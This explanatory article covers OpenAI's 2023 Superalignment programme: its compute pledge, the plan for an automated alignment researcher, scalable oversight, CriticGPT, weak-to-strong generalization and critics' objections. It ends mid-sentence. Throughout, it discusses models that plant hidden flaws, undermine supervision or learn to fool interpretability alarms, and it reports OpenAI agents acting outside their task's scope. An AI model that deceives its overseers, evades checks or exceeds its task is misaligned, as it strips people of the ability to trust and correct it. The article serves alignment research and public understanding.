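# OpenAI's July 2023 "Introducing Superalignment" announcement

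## What OpenAI announced on 5 July 2023

Superalignment was a research programme at OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, launched it on 5 July 2023 with a short post, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They announced a new team that they would lead together, gave themselves four years to solve the problem, and pledged 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by then. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then have it work on aligning stronger ones.

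Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what its designers intend, which is separate from how capable the system is. To illustrate the difference, Leike told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that one can picture a very competent sociopath who knows exactly what people want and decides not to do it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is well beyond that level. Leike had in mind a system vastly smarter than humans, perhaps also much faster, that could run as many copies working together.

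### The problem as Leike and Sutskever put it

OpenAI began by writing that superintelligence would be the most consequential technology people had ever invented and could help with many of the world's most important problems. It could also lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". OpenAI wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive "this decade", and gave no probability or argument for that date.

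The date is bolder because it refers to superintelligence rather than AGI. In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever explain that they chose the term "superintelligence" to stress a much higher level of capability, and that they aimed at the harder target because they were very unsure how fast the technology would develop. A method that could align only human-level systems would therefore fall short of their goal, even if it proved useful along the way.

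OpenAI wrote that handling the risk would take new institutions for governance and an answer to a technical question: "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" The company admitted that it did not know how to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI, or how to keep it from "going rogue".

OpenAI did have reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. People compare several of the model's responses to the same request and mark which they prefer. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict which responses people will like. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used this method to make ChatGPT.

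All of this depends on people being able to tell the better response from the worse one. Leike thought they mostly could in 2023, because the tasks people gave ChatGPT were not very complex. In an interview that summer with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he described what happens when they can't. Suppose a model writes a long program, and the person judging it misses some of the bugs. Training will then favour programs without bugs that people find, when the designers wanted programs without any bugs. Both lessons fit the feedback equally well, so we can't tell from the feedback alone which one the model has learned. A capable enough system might even plant a security hole of a kind its judges tend to overlook.

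Leike had a similar worry about questions of fact. When people believe something false, they reward the model for repeating it. When the model has information that its judges lack (his example was biology, which he said he knew little about), they can't reliably reward a correct answer, so the model learns to leave it out. He found it "kind of crazy" that RLHF worked as well as it did.

This is why the post claims that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". A footnote adds two other assumptions that could fail. The first is that models generalize well. So far they had tended to behave well even on tasks that differed from those on which people supervised them, but that might stop. The second is that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training, which was true in 2023 but might not be true of later models. If either assumption failed, even judges who never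 made a mistake would not be enough, because good behaviour in front of them would no longer be good evidence of behaviour elsewhere.

### The plan and the four-year goal

Leike and Sutskever's first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that would do alignment research. OpenAI would then use large amounts of compute to run it and, with its help, align stronger systems step by step.

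To align that first system, the team had three tasks, described here with the post's headings in parentheses. It would develop a training method that still works where people struggle to judge the results (scalable oversight and generalization). It would validate the trained model by searching automatically for bad behaviour (robustness) and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings (automated interpretability). It would also stress-test the whole procedure by training misaligned models on purpose and checking whether the other methods caught them (adversarial testing). Leike and Sutskever expected these priorities to change substantially as they learned more.

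Wiblin told Leike that many readers had taken the announcement to mean that OpenAI was going to train a very good machine learning researcher. Leike said the team's job was instead to work out how to make such a model trustworthy enough that people could rely on the alignment research it produced. He expected models able to do machine learning research to appear whether or not OpenAI built them.

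The deadline has also caused some confusion. The most prominent version of the goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", by mid-2027. Filan asked whether this meant only building the automated researcher. Leike said the four years also covered using that researcher to find out how to align something much smarter than people. He wanted to know after two years which techniques would make the automated researcher trustworthy, and to have mostly finished with that system after three. That leaves about a year for aligning superintelligence, with the AI doing most of the work. If models weren't capable enough by then, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent.

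He told Wiblin that nobody knew how much time there was, and that the four-year goal was a middle ground, ambitious but something the team could still imagine meeting. He did not present it as a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence would arrive.

The word "technical" also narrows the goal. Leike separated the question of how to align a system with a given set of human values from that of whose values to use, and the team took on only the first. In the post, he and Sutskever left misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias and the safety of current products such as ChatGPT to other work at OpenAI.

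According to a third footnote, a solution has to come with "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community", so OpenAI could not declare the problem solved on its own. This condition is demanding but vague. Leike and Sutskever named no judge and no standard of proof, and the researchers they hoped to convince disagreed about how hard the problem was. Still, Leike seems to have meant it. He told Filan that it is easy to convince yourself of whatever you have an incentive to believe, that his team was badly placed to audit OpenAI's systems because it was part of OpenAI, and that it would have to tell the public if it missed its goal. The footnote also allows for the team failing to reach very high confidence, in which case its findings might at least help OpenAI and everyone else plan.

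Leike and Sutskever called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success. They said they were optimistic because many ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. They described superintelligence alignment as "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and appealed to machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch to it. They also planned to share the results widely and to help align models that other companies had built.

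### Reading the compute promise

Leike and Sutskever make the pledge twice in the post, in slightly different words. In the body, they dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the problem of aligning superintelligence. In the summary under the title, they announce the new team and then say the compute goes "to this effort".

The 20% pledge applied to compute secured "to date", which Leike told both interviewers meant everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had already ordered. Later purchases did not count. For example, a company with 100 units of compute in July 2023 would pledge 20 units, which would be 2% of its total if it held 1,000 units by 2027. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would commit the same proportion of new compute, Leike said it depended on how things went. The team might need less than the 20%, or it might need more and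 have to ask for it.

Press coverage tended to miss that the pledge covered only compute OpenAI had already secured. The South China Morning Post dropped "to date" and wrote of 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which reads like a share of future purchases. Wiblin introduced his interview by referring to 20% of the company's computational resources, though he later raised the difference with Leike.

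The announcement is less clear about who was to receive the compute. Just after the pledge in the body, Leike and Sutskever call the Superalignment team the company's "chief basic research bet", but say they count on help from many other teams at every stage from developing a new method to using it in products. This wording commits the compute to the alignment problem rather than to one team. Leike read it that way about two weeks later, when he told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". For instance, his team might develop a method, and another team good at running things at scale might then use most of the compute on it.

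On the other hand, "this effort" in the summary comes straight after the words about starting a new team, so a reader could fairly take it to mean the team's own work. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in a *New Yorker* profile of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported the pledge as one to the team. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the passage and treats it as a plain promise. Fortune (2024) later reported that the team never received that compute. This settles whether OpenAI kept the promise if it covered only the team's work, but under the broad reading somebody would also have to count the compute that the rest of OpenAI used on aligning superintelligence. The broad reading seems to fit the text better, but it makes the promise much harder to check, and the post contains no schedule, unit of measurement or arrangement for reporting.

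Leike told Filan that the 20% figure had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious. A much larger one would have raised doubts about whether the company could keep to it while still training frontier models. He thought it was the largest single investment in alignment that anyone had made, and plausibly more than all the others combined. He wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quoted.

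### What was new in 2023

The central idea predated the announcement. On 24 August 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu had described three "pillars" of OpenAI's approach in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). The first was RLHF, which had gone well. People preferred InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained with RLHF, to an ordinary language model 100 times larger. The fine-tuning had used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's initial training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. The second pillar was to train models that help people judge other models' work. The third was to train AI systems to do alignment research.

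The reasoning behind the third pillar was much the same as in 2023. Nobody knew of a solution that would keep working however capable AI became, and Leike, Schulman and Wu thought one would be very hard to find. They aimed instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. Humans would hand over almost all of the intellectual work and spend more of their time reviewing it. They conceded that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if they weren't properly aligned, in which case the plan would achieve little.

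The July 2023 announcement had a deadline, a pledge of compute and Sutskever as an author, all of which the 2022 plan lacked. The research programme had also shifted somewhat. The 2022 plan listed robustness and interpretability as areas in which OpenAI was underinvesting, and a year later both were included in the three tasks. Generalization was a recent addition. Leike told Filan that he had originally hoped not to depend on it, because neural networks often do badly on material unlike their training data and researchers don't understand why very well. Sutskever had kept asking what could be done if they did understand it.

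The tone also changed. In 2022 the authors thought they could probably build a useful AI assistant for alignment research "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas", while in 2023 Leike and Sutskever called for scientific and technical breakthroughs. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about the assistant and the second is about superintelligence, but someone who read only the later post would get a rather different impression of how much OpenAI thought it could do with existing ideas.

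The Superalignment team grew out of OpenAI's alignment team, which Leike told Filan had two halves until 2022. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable models, especially GPT-4, and "scalable alignment" worked on problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT became a large product, the practical work moved into a project to improve it with RLHF, which involved many teams and probably more than a hundred people. The scalable half became Superalignment, and according to AIwire, Leike tweeted that most of the previous alignment team had joined.

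According to Farrow and Marantz, in passages that Zvi quotes, Altman had been talking about endowing a prize for alignment research, but during meetings in the spring of 2023 he dropped the subject and argued for an in-house team. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". He may have meant only that it gave safety-minded researchers a reason to stay at OpenAI. This means the company had something to gain from the announcement whether or not the research succeeded, but it is no evidence that the plan was insincere.

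When Filan interviewed Leike, the team had about 20 people. Leike expected it to have perhaps 30 by the end of the year and thought it unlikely to pass 100 within the four years. He was counting on the automated researchers to add the equivalent of millions of staff.

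## The case for building an AI alignment researcher first

Leike argued for starting with an automated alignment researcher in an essay of December 2022, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, and again when Filan and Wiblin interviewed him. The argument has four main premises:

1. People may be unable to align superintelligence by themselves.
2. It is much easier to align a system about as smart as the people who do alignment research.
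3. Judging alignment research is easier than doing it, so people can use such a system's work even when they couldn't have produced it.
4. AI labour scales with chips, so anyone who has one trustworthy AI researcher can get a great many more by buying compute.

If all four hold, people should concentrate on aligning the automated researcher and leave most of the work on superintelligence to it.

Leike told Wiblin that perhaps nobody alive could work out how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, but that people only have to align the next model, which he called GPT-N+1. If human researchers can do that, an aligned AI system as smart as they are should be able to align the model after it, and so on up to superintelligence. At every step, people need good grounds for trusting the new model before they hand it the research, because a misaligned model could help design its own successors.

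According to the essay, the automated researcher should be easier to align partly because it needs no internet connection, no lasting memory and not much knowledge of biology or human society. It doesn't have to be perfectly aligned, as long as people throw out any work they can't check. It can also be inefficient, because it only has to compete with human researchers, who are hard to hire in large numbers. A chatbot that lost a lot of ability while being made safer would lose customers. Leike admitted that the automated researcher's work would need closer scrutiny than most, because people would use that work to build the next generation of AI, which would give a misaligned system a route to power.

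Leike told Filan that AI progress might suddenly become very fast, and that only automated researchers, doing thousands of years' worth of work each week, could keep up. He expected capabilities research to speed up as well, but thought alignment would gain more because fewer people work on it. That depends on whether AI adds the same number of workers to each field or multiplies everyone's productivity. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers. If each group gets 10,000 AI workers, they end up nearly equal. If AI makes everyone 100 times as productive, alignment is still behind by ten to one.

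Leike told Filan he saw an 85% chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market where success stood at 15%, though Leike pointed out that the market was about success within four years. Leike's optimism came largely from how well RLHF had worked. He would have counted trouble aligning the models of 2022 as bad news, so he took the lack of it as good news.

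### Judging research and doing it

The plan depends most on the claim that research is easier to judge than to do. Leike's everyday examples are persuasive enough. It is easier to pick a good smartphone than to build one, and easier to see who is winning a football match than to play in it. His most relevant example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that tested its own reviewing by having separate committees judge the same papers. He estimates in the essay that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. The committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time.

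The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Committees can also agree and both be wrong, since reviewers can share a blind spot. Leike claimed only that the result holds for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS.

He also listed exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Work designed to deceive may also be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, someone can plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. If the code might be dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding what is wrong with it. So the claim is weakest for work by a system trying to fool its reviewers,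 which is the case the team most needed to guard against. Leike replied that if people can't judge alignment research, human researchers have the same problem, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince the others.

### Automating the work task by task

Leike pictured AI taking over one type of task from everybody, then another, rather than replacing employees one by one. If AI does a share *f* of the work in negligible time, people need only 1 − *f* of the time they needed before, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Automating 90% of the work gives 10 times the output, 99% gives 100 times and 99.9% gives 1,000 times. Leike told Filan that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9%.

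This assumes that people spend no time checking the AI's work. If checking a task takes 5% as long as doing it, automating 99% of the work still leaves people with 1% + 4.95% = 5.95% of the original hours, so output rises about 17-fold instead of 100-fold. Better ways to judge AI work would therefore make the research faster as well as safer.

Leike divided the tasks into ordinary machine learning work, such as writing and running experiments, and questions more specific to alignment, such as which experiments would improve oversight. He expected others to automate the ordinary work anyway, leaving his team the rest. Each task would be small and self-contained, such as reading a finished paper and suggesting what to try next, so no system would need to pursue goals over months or years. Filan objected that nobody can choose a good next step without considering the broader aims. Leike replied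 that people could describe those aims in the prompt, and could reward a suggestion as soon as it looked better than their own ideas instead of waiting years to see how it turned out.

Someone then has to combine the results, and small tasks done well may not add up to good research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes testing whether AI agents can correctly combine subtasks whose results are correlated. Ten independent checks that each miss a certain bug one time in ten will almost never all miss it. But if the checks share the same weakness, they could all miss it one time in ten, and an agent that treated them as independent would be far too confident.

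Automation has also turned out to be uneven. In August 2026, *When AI Designs AI* reported a test of six AI agents on six machine learning tasks, each with and without prepared reference material, which makes 72 combinations. The agents matched or beat the best human method in 10 of them. Eight of those 10 were on a single task, recognising emotions in text, and on three tasks no agent matched the best human method. Such unevenness limits the gains from automation. By the formula 1/(1 − *f*), if people still have to do one task in six and all six take equally long, output can't rise more than sixfold, however good the agents are at the other five.

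In 2023, Leike told Filan that the team had tried hard to use GPT-4 for alignment research and that it wasn't smart enough. He still wanted to settle on the techniques by mid-2025, so that most of the work in the remaining two years would be engineering.

### AI critics and planted flaws

The first group of techniques was scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. In the simplest version, one model writes a program and another writes a critique of it. A person who would have missed a bug can often confirm it after reading the critique. Because judging a critique is easier than judging the program, people can train the critic with RLHF and then use it to help train models on harder tasks. Repeating this with better assistants and harder tasks is called recursive reward modelling.

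Researchers can test whether a critic helps by adding a subtle error to a copy of a piece of work and comparing how often people catch the error with and without the critic's help. This works even when nobody knows the perfect answer, because the researchers only need to know that the altered copy is worse than the original.

Researchers can also check whether a model is leaving something out. Suppose they plant one bug in each of 100 programs. They train one copy of a model as a discriminator, which only labels programs as sound or flawed, and it flags 80 of the flawed programs and none of the originals. Another copy, asked to describe what is wrong, names the planted bug in 55. The discriminator-critique gap is 25 programs. In those, the model has information about the flaw that people don't get by asking for a critique. A small gap would be reassuring, because if a copy of the model had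 hidden malicious code in a program, the critic should have the same information and point the code out.

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI measured the gap somewhat differently in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They had a model write several answers, then compared the quality of the answer its discriminator rated highest with that of the answer that received the least severe critique. Choosing by critique worked better on simple tasks, partly because a person checked whether the critiques were valid, while the discriminator had no human help. In his essay, Leike called the gap surprisingly small but found it worrying that it didn't shrink as models got larger.

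The Superalignment team later gave a reason to doubt the measure. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) looked at the 10% of cases where their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong about a program. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of them. Leike had assumed that training a discriminator would draw out all of the model's relevant knowledge, and here it clearly hadn't. A small gap could therefore mean that the critic reports the problems the model can detect, or only that the discriminator is poor.

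In that study, McAleese and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether AI critics help with realistic code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least one time in three. The contractors then rated several critiques of each program without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family.

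Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. They were a fair sample of the people OpenAI paid for this work, but not of the best programmers. By a rough extrapolation, a model without CriticGPT's special training would have needed about 30 times as much initial training compute to match it.

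CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. In 24% of the cases where the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor agreed that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates the critic's effect a little, since the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged. Still, the critic found real errors that people had missed, on tasks quite unlike its training tasks.

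The least encouraging result, reported in the appendix, is that critiques made no significant difference when contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming competition problem without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspected that this was because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get each correct solution but had used little compute on the critiques. If so, critics may need about as much compute as the system they are checking, which fits the team's bet on compute but would make oversight expensive to run.

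The study covered only 2023-era models and short snippets of code. It did not include the final step of training a model on the improved ratings to see whether it wrote better code.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

People can't look at everything, even with good critics, so the team also studied how a model behaves on work that nobody has judged. Leike had warned in his essay that relying on this would mean "flying blind", and the team's later experiments tried to find out whether that was avoidable.

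In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors and a large one for a superhuman AI. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They hoped that the large model already had the relevant knowledge and that the small model's labels would be enough to bring it out.

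Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one image-recognition experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 vision model that got 56.6% right. A much stronger vision model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. The share of the gap recovered is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%.

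The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the results varied a great deal by task.

| Task | Gap recovered with weak labels alone | Effect of the best method tried |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Median rose from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and strongest student |
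| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Substantial gains, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | A gain of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points |

On the language tasks, the improvement came from rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the labels. On chess, it came from bootstrapping, in which the weak model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a larger one still. Bootstrapping is the closest thing in the study to a test of the plan's step-by-step approach, but Burns and colleagues found that it brought only small gains on language tasks and none on predicting preferences.

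The poor result on preferences matters most for alignment, because reward models in RLHF predict preferences. The researchers concluded that RLHF would probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work.

They also explained why even the good results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, so they might learn to copy their supervisors' mistakes. To test an extreme case, the researchers added the weak model's answer to every question, so that the student could repeat it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost nothing, and with the confidence method it fell from about 80% to 5%. The large models had also probably seen human-written text about many of the tasks during their initial training, but no such text will exist for superhuman skills. The image experiment partly addresses this second worry,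 since its student had never seen any labels.

Burns and colleagues listed the assumptions that a plan built on this method would need. For example, models would have to come out of initial training without hidden long-term goals, and moderately superhuman models would have to be around long enough to finish the work. They did not think these assumptions were necessarily true by default.

Later researchers kept the set-up. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, uses the same three models and formula. A mathematical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), supports the more cautious reading. It derives limits on the student's errors that depend on how accurate the weak supervisor is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. According to the paper, too much training on weak labels also makes the student fit the supervisor's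 mistakes, as Burns and colleagues had seen in their experiments. If humans are the weak supervisors, then the quality of their judgments still matters a lot, so generalization can't replace scalable oversight.

### Validation and adversarial testing

A model trained with these methods could behave well whenever people are watching and still not be aligned. Leike told Wiblin that the team therefore needed checks it had not used in training.

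For example, a tool might examine a model's internal workings and raise an alarm at signs of deception. If researchers train the model until the alarm stops, they may have removed the deception, or they may have taught the model to deceive in a way the tool can't detect. The alarm is silent in both cases, so they can no longer use it to tell whether the model is deceptive. Much the same happens if they never train on the alarm but keep making new models until one passes.

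Leike suggested to Filan that the team could get around this by training two models. It would train one with scalable oversight and check it with the generalization methods, and do the reverse with the other. The two models could then check each other's answers.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could serve as a check on both. Researchers can measure every artificial neuron exactly, but a neuron rarely stands for a single recognisable idea. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write an explanation of every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. Leike said the explanations generally weren't very good, though the method could cover a whole model. He thought interpretability might be unnecessary for alignment and wouldn't be enough by itself, but that it would be crazy not to try.

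The deliberately misaligned models were meant to test whether the checks could detect them, not to be repaired. Leike told Filan that lying consistently is probably hard for a model, and that the team could find out how hard by measuring how many hints and how much help the model needed to get past the checks.

The danger is that researchers might create what they are trying to prevent. Leike therefore ruled out training a model to copy itself out of the lab, in case it became good at doing so. Instead, the model would have a pointless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a command that does nothing. It would still have to deceive people to succeed, but its success would be harmless and easy for researchers to detect. Leike compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security by stealing a fake object.

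If the checks missed such a model, the team would know the checks were inadequate. Catching it would prove less, because a model that became deceptive by itself might deceive in ways nobody had thought to train.

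## Researchers' objections to the plan, and the replies

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence welcomed the announcement. Alex Lawsen, who followed AI risk closely, thought the plan looked close to ideal for one only a few sentences long. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the post's introduction an A+ and wrote that the pledge of compute far exceeded anyone's expectations. But he responded "Oh no" to the sentence about building an automated alignment researcher.

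Mowshowitz explained in a long post why he doubted the plan, and collected other people's objections from Twitter and the forum LessWrong. Leike answered many of them, including in a long comment under the post. Mowshowitz also bet against the team in a play-money market that put its chances of success at about 15%, although he thought 15% would be amazingly good for a problem this hard. He worried less about a failure that OpenAI recognized than about one it mistook for success before going on to build superintelligence.

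### Whether the plan is circular

Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, summed up the plan as building AGI in four years and then telling it to solve alignment. He told Reuters that people have to solve alignment before they build human-level AI, because otherwise they won't control it and it could do great damage before anyone got it to work on safety.

Leike replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a roughly human-level system only had to be aligned well enough to help. Leahy called this a sensible point, and said he was now concerned about how OpenAI would keep the system at human level.

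Mowshowitz was more worried about what happens after the first system. If A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D, he expected mistakes to accumulate as in a game of telephone. If each system had a 5% chance of passing on a serious, unnoticed flaw, the chance of getting through ten steps without one would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Leike answered that people can use an AI's idea without relying on the AI. For example, a model trained with RLHF might suggest a change to RLHF that makes models invent fewer facts. People could then run RLHF again with that change and get a better aligned model that inherits only the idea from the old one. In his terms, if humans (A) use a technique from one model (B) to align another (C), A is still aligning C.

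He compared the plan to writing the first compiler, a program that translates a programming language into the machine code a computer runs. Writing a modern compiler entirely in machine code would be impractical, but programmers can write a minimal one that way and use it to compile a better version written mostly in the new language. The process isn't circular, because the first compiler only has to be good enough to help make the second.

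This works if people can judge the technique. Invented facts are a favourable example, because people can check whether a model's statements are true. But if B proposes a new training method whose benefits appear only in situations too complicated for people to assess, they would have to rely on B's assessment or that of similar models. C's alignment would then depend on B's after all.

Compilers have this weakness too. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to certain programs and copies this behavior into any new compiler it compiles. A programmer could read all of the new compiler's source code and find nothing wrong.

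Leike could say that people should reject any technique they can't check, which fits his earlier view that they should throw out unverifiable work. That would keep the plan from being circular, but it would also limit the automated researchers to work people can check. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether such work is enough to align superintelligence.

Leike also argued that if the smartest humans could solve the hard problem, an equally smart AI should be able to solve it too, and if they couldn't, no plan driven by humans would work. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants people to align superintelligence without AI help, but it is weaker against people who would rather not build superintelligence yet. An AI that can solve the problem also might not give people an honest answer. Mowshowitz also thought people could put much more effort into the problem themselves.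 Only hundreds of people were working on alignment in 2023, and nobody had put an industrial amount of compute into it.

OpenAI still had a version of this difficulty three years later. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI had no satisfactory theory of how models generalize and probably couldn't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Such a theory would help people decide how far to trust that AI, so they would have to rely on it somewhat before they had the best grounds for trusting it. Pachocki wanted to proceed gradually, using automated research to build up the evidence of safety for each more capable system.

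### Whether AI is useful before it is dangerous

Leahy said his opinion of the plan depended on the answer to his question about keeping the system at human level. Mowshowitz had asked the same thing. He argued that a system below human level wouldn't be much help, and that OpenAI couldn't align one far above it and might not notice that the system had become too capable. He also doubted that "human-level" meant much for a system whose strengths and weaknesses are so unlike a person's.

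Leike replied that models were moving through the range of human ability relatively slowly. GPT-4 was better than some people and worse than others on many tasks, and he put it overall at about the level of a well-read college undergraduate. He said researchers could measure how ability grew with scale and be ready when models became useful. He agreed that models were vastly better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, but expected a period in which they would be very useful for alignment research if they were sufficiently aligned.

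By late 2026 there was good evidence of how quickly AI models were improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

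At that rate, AI would take about 20 months to get from tasks that fill a working week (40 hours) to tasks that fill a working year (2,000 hours), a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. This is slow enough for researchers to study the systems in between, as Leike expected, but still fast for a plan that allowed four years, especially if people need months to find out whether each new system is trustworthy.

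Agents had also become useful for research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI's agents did less well without that direction. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a model after training).

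Results were weakest on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is a large part of alignment research, so this result matters more to the plan than a good score on coding.

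Models had already gained some dangerous abilities. Pachocki wrote that they were becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. He also described an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents acted outside the scope of their task. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but did not follow the spirit of the values they had learned in other settings.

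Leike seems to have been right about the pace, and Mowshowitz right that there is no single human level. AI systems became very good at hacking before they could design a useful safety test. That order is bad for the plan, though it doesn't show that any useful AI would be too dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low. But METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

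### Capabilities research under another name

Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, asked why OpenAI wanted an automated alignment researcher at all. Building one seemed to her basically the same as building AGI, and she suggested that the team work directly on oversight, validation and adversarial testing instead. Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, found it odd to respond to the danger of more capable AI by building more capable AI faster, though he didn't think the approach was bad.

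Leike gave Mowshowitz much the same reply he gave Wiblin. He said that others would automate machine learning research in any case, and that his team was only working out how to align such a system so that people could use it for alignment as soon as it existed. Belrose's proposal was therefore close to what Leike said the team would be doing anyway.

Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher who had praised the commitment of resources, wasn't reassured. He agreed that if AI was already speeding up AI research, people might as well use it for alignment, but he said Leike hadn't explained why it was acceptable for the same tool to speed up capabilities.

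Leike's one argument that the harm would be limited was that AI progress had come mostly from compute rather than research. In his 2022 essay, he estimated that the compute used for AI had doubled every 3.4 months, while the efficiency of the methods had doubled only every 16 months. At those rates, compute would grow about 26-fold in the time it took efficiency to double. If so, automating research would speed up the less important source of progress. Leike gave this argument little weight because the trend might not last and somebody might find a much better type of model.

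He also thought companies would have an incentive to spend more on alignment if AI made it easier, since everyone who develops AGI wants it to be aligned with them. Mowshowitz replied that the incentive is much too weak, because a company gets the benefits of building AGI first but suffers only a small part of the harm if the AGI kills everyone.

Leike was right that automated research was coming, and it has affected the speed of progress more than his compute argument would suggest. METR investigated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work and found that capabilities there had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, as Cotra (2026) reported in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI was probably the main reason this faster pace continued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,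 gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the investigation, worked out how much AI would have to speed up the researchers themselves:

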